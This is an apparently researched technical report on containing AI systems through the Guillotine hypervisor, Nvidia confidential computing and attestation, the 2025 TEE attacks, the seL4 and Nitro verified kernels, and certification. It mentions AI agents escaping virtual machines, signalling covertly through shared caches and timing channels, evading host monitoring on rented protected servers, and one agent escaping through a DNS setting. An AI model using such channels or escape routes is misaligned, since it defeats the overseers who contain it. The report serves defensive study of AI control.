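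Guillotine's design does not fully cover current AI servers. Its rule against new programs applies to the model's CPU cores, but a GPU runs its own programs, which the CPU sends to it, so the hypervisor would have to check these as well. Large models also run on several GPUs that exchange data over direct connections, without passing through a CPU port. Researchers have shown that such a connection can leak information between virtual machines.

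Edera expects the checks to slow communication with the GPUs considerably. The delay depends on the number of separate instructions. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, and each token needs 1,000 instructions to the GPU. In the *Airlock* prototype, Abdollahi and colleagues measured a round trip of about 10 microseconds for a signal between two protected virtual machines. If each instruction had to wait that long, the checks would add 10 milliseconds to every token and reduce the speed to 33 tokens a second. Sending instructions in batches would reduce the delay, but the hypervisor would still have to decide whether each batch was safe.

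Some of the control could instead be built into the GPU or other AI chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip that could stop it from working without authorisation. Several parties might have to approve the chip's use, much like Guillotine's administrators. This would control the chip that does most of the computation, but an off-switch cannot check what an authorised model sends. The two proposals could therefore work together, although both would need new chips.

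### From proposal to working system

Mickens and colleagues describe no prototype of Guillotine, and nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026. Without one, nobody can measure the design's speed or test it with capable agents. Guillotine's safety depends on the misbehaviour detector, which Mickens and colleagues leave to others to design.

Guillotine's original design requires special chips from the start, because ordinary processors lack the separate memory and control connections it needs. *Governed MCP* (2026) makes it sound closer to existing systems by describing it as running on ordinary processors, with special chips as a later step. At the standard level, the model can use the internet through a monitored port, although Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, calls Guillotine "air-gapped".

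*Airlock* is the most similar working system because its supervisor is also out of the agent's reach, but it leaves channels through shared hardware open, and its paper does not cite Guillotine. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each and found that the tasks took 7 percent longer on average than when the supervisor and agent shared one virtual machine. The tasks spent most of their time waiting for the AI model, which ran elsewhere, so the result gives little indication of how much checking GPU traffic would slow tasks down. The tests also used a development board that imitated the required Arm features, because no commercial chip had them yet.

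Guillotine would raise companies' costs, and the technology alone would not make them use it. Mickens and colleagues therefore want laws that require it for models posing the greatest risks and reduce legal liability for companies that comply. Inspectors would visit in person to check the kill switches and look for tampering or for extra hardware that a model might have persuaded technicians to install.

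Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, sees the proposal as a way to give AI safety policies the robust technical enforcement they commonly lack. This criticism of the policies is fair, but requiring the machine by law would be premature because nobody has built it. A regulator could start with the parts that already work, such as monitored network access and a switch that disconnects the cables.

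An operator can also imitate part of the design with two ordinary computers. One runs the model, and its only data cable leads to the other, which checks every request before passing it on. The two computers share no processor, cache or memory. The GPUs stay in the first computer and run at full speed, but the second computer cannot inspect them or pause the model mid-calculation. It can only block the model's messages, or cut the first computer's power if the operator adds a switch.

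## Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

Confidential computing, which customers can already buy, protects a model from the owner of the machine it runs on, the reverse of what Guillotine would do. If a start-up rents an ordinary GPU server to run its own model, the weights and the users' prompts sit unencrypted in memory, so the server's owner, the host, can read them through the hypervisor. With confidential computing, the host still runs the server but sees only encrypted data.

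### The protected virtual machine

The protection begins on the CPU, where AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX creates a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. An engine on the processor chip encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back (Gu, Valdez et al., *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, gives it processor time and handles its network traffic and drives. But an administrator who copies the virtual machine's memory can't read it, and neither can an AI that escapes from another customer's virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor.

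The start-up no longer has to trust the host's software, but it has to trust the maker of the processor. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), this means trusting that AMD has built no hidden access into the chip, stores its root keys safely, and supplies security firmware without exploitable flaws. The start-up also has to trust its own program, because a badly written one can leak the weights.

### Adding the GPU

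A GPU has to have the weights in readable form to calculate with them. It is a separate chip, and the host can watch or alter the data that travels to it over PCIe, the connection between the two. Nvidia therefore extends the protection in four steps:

1. When the GPU starts, a security processor on it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before running it.
2. The GPU closes off a protected region of its memory. The host cannot read this region, and the management controller gets only basic information about the card's health.
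3. The driver in the protected virtual machine opens an authenticated session with the GPU. The two agree on a secret and derive from it the keys for their different kinds of traffic.
4. To send data, the driver encrypts it and leaves it in a staging area in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it inside the protected region.

The host can read the staging area, but the data in it is encrypted. Each message carries a tag calculated with the key, and the tag no longer matches if somebody alters the message. Both sides also count the messages, so the host cannot record one and send it again later (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The host can still delay or discard messages, and it can see how many there are and when they are sent.

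Customers have to trust Nvidia about much of this, because outsiders can check little of it. Most of the firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed the H100's design by intercepting traffic between its parts and reading Nvidia's patents. They still could not establish which of two security processors performs the attestation, though they point out that this makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary.

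### From one GPU to a rack

A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least four of the GPUs in a DGX B300, so the data that passes between GPUs also needs protection. Protecting this data is the main change from Nvidia's Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) to its successor, Blackwell (including the B200 and B300).

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Several GPUs in one protected virtual machine | All eight in the server | Up to eight |
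| NVLink traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted through the staging area | The same, or encrypted directly on the link if the CPU supports it |

On Hopper, Nvidia left out NVLink encryption to make the GPUs faster. One customer has to take the whole server, so no other customer's software can reach the unencrypted links. Nvidia attests the configuration of the GPUs and the four switches that connect them.

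On Blackwell, two customers can each use some of the GPUs behind the same switches, and the host's software decides which GPUs the switches connect. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two such customers at once on a B300 server, and each saw only its own two GPUs. But they found that a customer cannot verify the software that sets up the switches or the routes it has programmed, so the customer has less evidence about this part of the machine than about the rest. NVLink encryption should still keep the contents secret if the host misroutes the traffic.

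Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists this encryption among Blackwell's improvements. Yin and Wang say that the GPU only blocks access to the memory, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. The difference matters only if an attacker opens the GPU's package to reach the memory, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

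Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls the NVL72 the first system to offer this protection at rack scale.

### How the start-up decides to release its weights

Encryption alone would not help the start-up much, because the host could offer it an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was a protected one. The start-up therefore stores its weights on the server in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere, on a computer that the host does not control. That computer hands over the key only after an attestation:

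1. The key server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The reply has to include this number, so the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
2. The chips supply their measurements. A measurement is a checksum of firmware, software or settings, which the hardware records as they load. The CPU measures the virtual machine, and the GPU measures its own firmware and configuration.
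3. Each chip signs its report. The GPU's signing key derives from another key that Nvidia burned into the chip at the factory and that only one of its security processors can read.
4. The key server checks the signatures through a chain of certificates. The chip's certificate carries the signature of a higher one, and so on up to a root certificate that belongs to AMD, Intel or Nvidia. An intact chain shows that the chip is genuine. The server also checks that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate.
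5. The key server compares the measurements with the values it expects. Nvidia publishes these values for its firmware and drivers, and the start-up calculates them for its own software.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected virtual machine. The weights become readable only there and in the GPU. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

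Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls the key server a "key broker", which can pass some of the checking to services run by Nvidia or Intel. The start-up already trusts these companies to make the chips, so using their services requires little extra trust.

The procedure usually takes place once, when the server starts, so the report does not reveal a later break-in. A measurement also covers only what its designers included. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that the security company Trail of Bits identified incomplete measurements as a major source of flaws in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. If a program reads a setting that nobody measured, the host can change the program's behavior without changing its checksum.

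### What it costs in speed

Two groups outside Nvidia measured how confidential computing affects the performance of Blackwell GPUs in 2026. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Yin and Wang tested B300s. Both groups ran the same work with confidential computing on and off, on servers with Intel's TDX. Nvidia published its own results in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

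| Measured by | GPUs | Model and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training the company's own models | 10–13% |
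| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, about one request a second | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard software | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, standard software | 28% |
| Nvidia | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% |

Confidential computing barely slows the calculations themselves. In Yin and Wang's test on a B300, matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic in a language model, ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction from the CPU to a single GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One model needed about 185 instructions for each step, in which it writes one token for every user it is serving. The expected delay was therefore about 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the 2.28 they measured. Without protection, a step took 4.5 milliseconds, so throughput fell by a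 third.

Software that sends the instructions in one bundle avoids most of this delay. Yin and Wang traced the loss on their B300 mainly to small data copies, not to instructions, and recovered 57 percent of it by changing one setting. They also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 to 8.4 seconds with a loader written for the protected mode.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because every byte needs encryption. This explains most of the slowdown in training, when the GPUs exchange data constantly. It also explains why MiniMax-M2.7 lost less performance on four GPUs than on eight. With short answers of 256 tokens, the performance loss on eight GPUs rose to 14 percent.

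Confidential computing may slow faster hardware by a larger percentage. With the same software and model, performance fell by about 10 percent on a cheaper Blackwell card and 26 percent on the B300. The B300 lost more because it finished its calculations sooner but waited just as long for its data.

Nvidia claims in a headline that its GPUs keep up to 98 percent of normal performance, but the 14 settings in its own table average a loss of nearly 4 percent. The outside groups also have a commercial interest, since Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang for Phala, both confidential-computing companies. Both groups published some results showing large performance losses, which is some reason to believe their results showing small ones. Yin and Wang mostly ran each test once, so their figures are better evidence of large losses than of small differences. A start-up with engineers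 who can adapt its software should expect to lose a few percent of performance when it serves a model, while one that installs standard software could lose a third.

### What the 2025 attacks did to signed reports

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated some of these protections. Two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on systems with an older type of memory. A third, TEE.fail, worked on current Intel and AMD processors. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the protected virtual machine on the CPU.

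The damage to attestation may be worse than the loss of any one server's secrets. The researchers obtained keys that processors use to sign their reports. A host with such a key could run the start-up's software without protection and sign a report that describes a protected virtual machine. The signature would be valid and the measurements would match, so the key server would release the weights. Gloria Z adds that whoever has a chip's key can sign a report about any software without having the chip. One compromised processor could therefore put at risk every customer who accepts reports from any genuine chip.

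CyberInsider reports that the researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025 and that all three acknowledged the findings. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope, and AMD took the same position. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to guard against.

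Schneier's argument is stronger than the manufacturers' when the customer distrusts the host itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* observes that AMD's threat model treats the cloud company as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but as trusted when it looks after the hardware, although the same company usually does both. Nvidia is less clear than its partners about physical attacks. Its August 2025 white paper promises protection against "basic physical attacks" and excludes only "sophisticated" ones, yet Schneier's post describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple. The manufacturers' position is easier to defend if the customer mainly fears remote intruders, because an AI that broke into the host's network would still need somebody in the building to carry out a physical attack.

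Some such attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only way to extract the root of AMD's signing keys from the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed those keys so that a machine with outdated firmware could not pass as an updated one. Customers can refuse attestation reports from that generation, but only if they know about the flaw.

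Before the 2025 attacks, AMD had added a boot-time check against an earlier physical attack, BadRAM. The attestation report includes the result, but Battering RAM got around the check. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes countering physical attacks by having an organisation endorse particular machines. The start-up could then reject a report from a chip that somebody had bought second-hand and attacked at home. But it would have to trust the endorsing organisation, and if that were the host, the start-up would again be trusting the company that the encryption was meant to keep out.

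### Protection from the host does not restrain the model

None of these protections limits what the model does. If the start-up's model were an agent that began breaking into other companies' computers, the processor would still encrypt its memory, and an attestation would still confirm that the approved software had started.

Nvidia states that the protection does not cover flaws in the customer's program or the program's network connections. Gloria Z gives a harmless example in which a user puts an agent in a protected environment on AWS and confirms by attestation that it is running her exact software. The agent gets its decisions from Claude, so it sends every prompt to Anthropic, and her data leaves the protected environment even though the protection has not failed.

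Nvidia's design also runs each workload in a lightweight virtual machine to protect the host from its customers. The virtual machine is made with Kata Containers, one of the projects that needed fixes after OpenAI's red-team tests. This protection depends on ordinary software, and encrypting the memory does not make the virtual machine harder to escape from.

The host can still cut the power, block the network or limit how much data leaves, as the SL5 standard does for weights. Confidential computing also doesn't prevent the host from refusing to run a program. This is an advantage to anyone who may need to stop an agent, though a customer may see it as a weakness.

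The host cannot read the prompts or the model's reasoning, so it could not run a monitor like OpenAI's without the customer's cooperation. The protected mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters, because they could reveal information about the work. An AI with a stolen credit card could rent a protected server, and the host would see only the server's network traffic, power use and bill. Such a server would stand out less as more customers use the technology for legitimate reasons.

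### Proving to outsiders what a data centre runs

An inspector could rely on the same attestation as the start-up. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, demonstrated an early version of this with the company Mithril Security. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a model's owner leasing it to a borrower, who runs it on his own machines but cannot read the weights. The owner receives reliable reports of how much the borrower uses the model and can switch it off remotely. If the borrower removed the off-switch, the software's measurement would change and attestation would fail. The demonstration ran on Intel CPUs, and the institute conceded that it was too slow and too exposed to known attacks to use as it was.

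*PAL\*M* (2026) proposes using TDX and an H100 to attest to the properties of large generative models. It assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically. An inspector could hardly rely on that assumption when the company under inspection owns the building.

Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of MIRI's governance programme, describes how the method could support regulation or a treaty. A company would build safety filters and a tamper-evident log into the software that runs its models. Inspectors would review the code and use hardware attestation to verify that this exact software was running. They could then confirm, without reading anyone's conversations, that every prompt on that system passes through the filters. iPhones already make a similar check against a public log before they send a request to Apple's servers.

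She divides the inspector's task into three parts: checking that the company's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Attestation helps with the first two but does little to show completeness, because an attestation report describes one virtual machine and the host can start another beside it. The second machine could run a forbidden model, and its encryption would hide the model from the inspector just as it hides an honest customer's data.

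Even a small hidden share of a data centre's capacity could matter. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, one percent of its capacity is 10¹⁷ operations a second. That one percent would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the stricter limit on training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

Gloria Z suggests several ways to look for hidden work:

- Inspectors can compare the declared work with the data centre's power use and network traffic, which differ between training and answering prompts.
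- They can ask a GPU, at random moments, for a quick calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared weights are in its memory.
- They can repeat a random sample of the declared work inside another protected machine and compare the results.

She admits that nobody has settled on a design that gives a tight limit on hidden work. The comparison with power use seems the most promising starting point because it doesn't require trusting the chips, although a one-percent discrepancy might be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

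The inspector also has to trust the companies that make the chips. Anyone who controls AMD's, Intel's or Nvidia's root keys can certify a false report, and a rival government may not trust three American companies. Gloria Z considers this a harder problem than the known attacks, which she expects manufacturers to fix over time. She recommends chips with published designs, and some products already include open security components. But a published design does not prove that a particular chip follows it, or that nobody kept a copy of the key the factory put inside.

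## The seL4 kernel: what a proof of isolation covers

A mathematical proof can confirm that a small enough kernel keeps programs apart, whereas an attestation can only confirm which software a server started. The best-known kernel with such a proof is seL4, which the Australian research group NICTA developed in the 2000s. It is a microkernel, which does only the few jobs that need full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory and passing messages. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, while Linux has tens of millions. Drivers and file systems run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, so a flaw in one of them does not automatically give an intruder control of the whole machine.

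### Permissions that a program cannot forge

On seL4, a program can act only through capabilities, each of which is a permission to use one particular object, such as a block of memory, in particular ways. The kernel keeps the capabilities in its own memory, where programs cannot edit them, and a program uses one by giving its position in a list. On an ordinary computer, a program can ask for any file by name, and the kernel checks whether to allow it.

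Suppose a machine runs an AI agent and a program that stores passwords. The agent's list has two entries:

1. Read and write the agent's own memory.
2. Send messages to a program that displays text.

Neither entry leads to the password program. If the agent asks for entry 3, the kernel finds nothing there and refuses. The 2013 paper *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, explains that a program can make up an address but not a capability. The agent could therefore try every number without gaining any new access, whereas it might eventually guess a password.

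The display program could break this isolation if it had a capability to the password program and passed it to another program. Passing a capability requires a special right. A 2011 proof showed that no program's authority can grow as long as nobody sets up that right between partitions, the groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart.

### The 2009 proof

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification says. The specification describes the effect of every request a program can make, but not how the kernel carries it out. In symbols, the property is:

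behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

The team proved that the kernel does only what its specification allows. They first proved that a detailed design follows the specification, then that the C code follows the design. The proof places no limits on what programs running on the kernel do, so it also holds for malicious programs. If the assumptions are true, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or take it over through a buffer overflow, a common flaw in which too much input overwrites neighbouring memory.

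People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. The proof has 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. Klein and colleagues put the effort at about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the seL4 proof itself and nine on tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and programming the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. They expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six.

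Student projects and work on a version for other processors had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips such as typing errors, but a lot of them could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. A few student projects are not a thorough test programme, so the comparison is a little unfair to testing, but 144 defects is a large number for so short a program.

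Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say the code now has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third of the size of the code when both are in the same notation, and much easier to reason about. This is a fair answer, but someone still has to check the specification. If it allowed the agent to read the passwords, a correct kernel would allow it as well.

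### The proof about information flow

Murray and colleagues did that work in 2013, proving a form of "noninterference". Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains the idea with two simple machines. Each has two registers, which store one number each, and only one register is public. The machines start with the same public number but different private numbers, so an observer who sees only the public register cannot tell them apart. Both machines then run the same program. If the observer can tell them apart afterwards, the program has leaked something about the private number.

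For seL4, the two machines become two possible states of one computer, s and t, and the observer is a partition, p. Slightly simplified, the property is:

(s ~sched t) ∧ (s ~q t for every q in sources(n, s, p)) ⟹ sₙ ~p tₙ

- s ~q t means that everything partition q may observe is the same in both states.
- "sched" is the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides whose turn it is to run.
- sources(n, s, p) is the set of partitions, including p itself, that may send information to p within n steps, directly or through others.
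- sₙ and tₙ are any states that the computer can reach from s and t in n steps.

Only the scheduler and the partitions permitted to send information to a partition can affect what it observes.

Suppose the agent has a page of memory that a logging program can read, and the agent can signal the logger when new data is ready. The logger has no permission to send anything back. The logger's set of sources contains the agent and the logger, while the agent's contains only the agent. If two states differ only in what the logger has recorded, then by the formula the agent sees the same thing in both, however long it runs, so it cannot learn what the logger has recorded about it. Monitoring an agent without letting it study the monitor requires this property.

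The proof took 51 person-months. Nearly half of that went into making the specification more exact, because wherever it allowed more than one behaviour, the kernel's choice could have depended on secret data. The proof also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. A program could delete its own capability and observe the effect to learn whether a program in another partition still had one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring that a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary be kept where no program can reach it.

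### What the proof assumes

The information-flow proof holds only if several other things are true:

| Assumption | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as its documentation says | A processor flaw lets the agent read the passwords |
| The start-up code prepares the kernel correctly | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| The first program hands out the right capabilities | The agent receives one that leads to the password program |
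| The kernel runs on a single processor core | Two cores change the same kernel data at once |
| Devices have no direct access to memory | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| Only the timer can interrupt a program | A partition learns when another's devices are active |

The third assumption is that the people who build the system distribute its capabilities correctly. When seL4 starts, the first program has every capability. It gives each partition its share and then destroys itself, and the proof applies only from that moment. If it gives the agent too many capabilities, the kernel will enforce the wrong policy.

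Researchers have since removed or weakened some of the original proof's assumptions. One was that the compiler correctly translates C code into the instructions that the processor runs. The blog microkerneldude describes a later proof that these instructions match the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues also describe a tool that sets up the first capabilities automatically.

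Murray and colleagues argue that evaluators can now concentrate on checking the proof's assumptions, which is much simpler than checking isolation directly. This is convincing for the configuration, because an inspector can read a list of capabilities, but less so for the hardware, because almost nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect a modern processor.

### Timing channels and time protection

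The proof does not cover the exact timing of events, so two programs may still use timing to signal to each other. Murray and colleagues describe one such channel in seL4's scheduler. The scheduler gives partitions fixed turns, but a partition can run slightly over by making a request to the kernel just before its turn ends, which makes the next partition start late. If two partitions alternate in turns of ten milliseconds, the first can either overrun or finish on time 50 times a second, which makes a channel of up to 50 bits a second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds.

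Shared caches are a bigger problem, as OpenAI's red team found when its agents used one to communicate between virtual machines. "Time protection" is the seL4 developers' name for preventing such channels in the kernel. It combines three methods:

- At the end of each turn, the kernel clears the core's small caches and its stored predictions, so the next partition finds no traces.
- The kernel divides a large cache among the partitions by giving each one memory that uses a different part of it. Engineers call this cache colouring.
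- The kernel waits until a fixed moment before it starts the next partition, which hides both an overrun and the time that clearing took.

The developers tested a prototype on Intel and Arm processors and published the results in 2019. The prototype greatly reduced the leaks and slowed the system only slightly, but some leaks remained because the processors had no instruction for clearing some of their internal state. Researchers later found that software alone could not clear all such state on a simple open-source RISC-V processor either. They added one instruction to clear it, which closed all five channels they tested and required negligible extra hardware.

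The overhead depends mainly on how often the kernel switches between partitions. If clearing and waiting took 50 microseconds, a partition would lose about 0.5 percent of its time with ten-millisecond turns and about 5 percent with one-millisecond turns. Dividing the cache has a separate drawback, since every program gets less of it.

Cloud companies avoid much of the switching by giving each customer whole cores, as Guillotine would do for its hypervisor. In AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a typical virtual machine with 16 virtual processors has eight physical cores to itself. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove every timing channel from ordinary hardware. Like Lampson, they recommend limiting how fast the channels can carry data.

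### The attack on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in practice in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software of a computer on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and used seL4 to keep the software's parts separate.

In the summer of 2015 a red team spent six weeks attacking the helicopter's computer. DARPA gave the team control of one part of the computer from the start, which is more than a real attacker could expect. The team could do as it liked inside that part, but it could not break out or disturb the helicopter's operation. In February 2017 malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the helicopter in flight. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

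The exercise is valuable because it tested assumptions behind the proof, such as those about the configuration and the hardware. The red team was also in much the same position as an AI agent with full control of its own virtual machine. But they were trying to disrupt the helicopter, so their failure is no evidence that they could not have leaked data slowly through a timing channel. They were also human and had six weeks, whereas a company could now have hundreds of AI agents attack the same system for longer. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

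### Amazon's verified isolation engine

AWS brought this kind of proof to a commercial cloud in June 2026, when it released servers with its Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) cites a report that these servers are the first in a major public cloud to run verified isolation software. That software, the Nitro Isolation Engine, is a small program that runs beneath AWS's existing hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine is created and how much memory it gets, but it can no longer access a customer's memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one. An intruder who took over the hypervisor would therefore still be subject to those checks.

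The proof for AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine resembles those for seL4. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of proof, which show that the engine behaves as specified, that one virtual machine cannot alter another's private data, and that an observer learns nothing about that data except what the rules allow. The Graviton5 processor has 192 cores, so AWS could not limit itself to a single core. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes separate proofs for the locks that stop cores from interfering with each other.

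AWS's announcements differ on how much of the engine the proof covers. Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". But Saidi wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, at the release, that the proof covers the requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues also list parts they have yet to add, including managing PCI devices. The narrower accounts are probably more reliable because they are later and more specific. The omission matters for AI because GPUs, drives and network cards are generally PCI devices.

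Saidi also calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Columbia Engineering used similar words in 2021 for SeKVM, a verified hypervisor its researchers had built. Saidi's claim is easier to accept if "cloud" means a service customers can rent.

Anyone can download seL4 with its proofs and rerun the checker. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs. An inspector could leave the 330,000 lines to the checker but would still have to read the specification and the assumptions, including that the compiler and hardware are correct.

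### Proofs written with AI

The main obstacle to more such proofs is the labour they require, and every change to the code requires more. In one case, Klein and colleagues changed less than 5 percent of seL4 and needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

Language models are well suited to this work in one respect, because a proof checker rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. In 2025 researchers tested general-purpose models on FSCQ, a file system with an existing proof, and the models proved 38 percent of its theorems and 57 percent of the simpler ones. In 2026 another group reported that a small model trained for the task had proved about half of a sample of 660 theorems from seL4.

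These figures probably overstate how close the models are to replacing experts. People had already worked out which theorems to prove, and the finished proofs were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. In the first step of the 2009 proof, 80 percent of the effort went into establishing invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that remain true whatever the kernel does. A team starting on a new kernel has to discover its invariants before proving them.

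The checker also cannot verify that a specification describes what people want. If a model wrote both the specification and the proof, it could prove something true but useless, by mistake or on purpose. This would be especially bad if the software were meant to contain a similar model. People should therefore write the specification, or at least read it closely, even if a machine writes the proof.

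### Why a verified kernel does not verify an AI server

A company that ran seL4 on the CPUs of a DGX B300, with the agent in one partition and the password program in another, would have to break several of the proof's assumptions. The server has many cores, and its GPUs and network cards need direct access to memory to move data fast enough. Murray and colleagues expected that an IOMMU, a component that restricts which memory each device can reach, might allow them to relax the ban on direct access. The proof would then also depend on the IOMMU.

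Even with this fixed, the model's weights would be in the GPUs' memory, which the CPU's kernel does not control. The GPU firmware controls which job can read which data, and most of it is closed-source. Two jobs on one GPU could still exchange messages through the shared chip, as they did in the GH200 experiment. The network cards run their own software, and the management controller operates independently of the kernel.

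The GPU driver would be an ordinary program on seL4, so an intruder who broke into it would not automatically control the kernel. But the driver handles the weights and prompts, and a flaw in it could leak them through any connection the driver is allowed to use. Proving the driver correct would be a huge task. The seL4 part of the 2009 proof took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a driver with a million lines would need more than 1,200 person-years, and the true figure could be higher because the parts of a large program interact in more ways.

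A company could make better use of the existing proof in the two-computer imitation of Guillotine by running seL4 on the computer that checks the AI server's messages. That computer would need no GPU. Because text takes little bandwidth, one core and slow network cards without direct memory access would be enough. The kernel would isolate the program connected to the AI server from the one connected to the outside, and data could pass between them only through a checking program, perhaps with a verified protocol like those in RAND's design. The company would still have to prove the checking program correct or test it, but that program could be thousands of lines long instead of millions.

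## Testing and certifying isolation

The seL4 proof depends on assumptions that someone must check on the actual machine. Other isolation claims also need checking, but some are too broad to check. For example, "This system cannot be reached" covers every attacker, route and future date. In its work on safety arguments, Anthropic considers it probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically, and treats a bound on the probability of catastrophe as the ideal.

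An operator can justify a narrower claim, such as "from March to May, nobody outside this room can exchange data with this server except as plain text through this cable". An inspector can check the dates, the room, the cable and the text format separately.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it supports | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design argument | The plans contain no forbidden route | Somebody built or configured the system differently |
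| Proof | The software meets its specification | An assumption is false, or the specification leaves out timing |
| Certification | One version of a product met a standard | The owner has since updated it or uses it in a different setting |
| Attack testing | Particular attackers failed in the time they had | There is a route that nobody tried |

In Irregular's tests, a set-up mistake connected supposedly offline agents to the internet, which is an example of the first error. OpenAI's training environment may be an example of the last. OpenAI tested its research environments by attacking them during the August pause, but in September an agent got out through a DNS setting that either the testers had missed or somebody had changed after the tests.

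A second kind of evidence usually adds more than further evidence of the same kind. Two firms that review a design may both work from an outdated wiring diagram that omits a network cable, while a tester who tries to open a web page from the machine would discover the connection in a minute. That tester would probably not notice a slow timing channel, but someone writing a proof of isolation might find it because they have to account for everything a program can observe.

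### What existing certificates cover

Three established schemes apply to parts of an isolated system:

| Scheme | What evaluators examine | Who examines it | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A product, such as an operating system or data diode | A licensed laboratory, under a national authority | The authority can extend the certificate for a minor change, but a major one needs a new evaluation |
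| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module, meaning the chip, card or software that encrypts data | An accredited laboratory, whose results NIST and its Canadian partner review | The new version needs validation, with shorter procedures for some changes |
| US cross-domain requirements | A device that passes data between networks of different classification | A government-approved laboratory, then officials responsible for the site | The approval applies to a version, and a significant change needs reassessment |

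Common Criteria is an international standard with seven assurance levels. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist and the conditions in which people will use it. At level 1, a laboratory mostly tests the product's functions. At level 4, it also studies the design and some of the source code, and at level 7 the manufacturer must supply a formally verified design.

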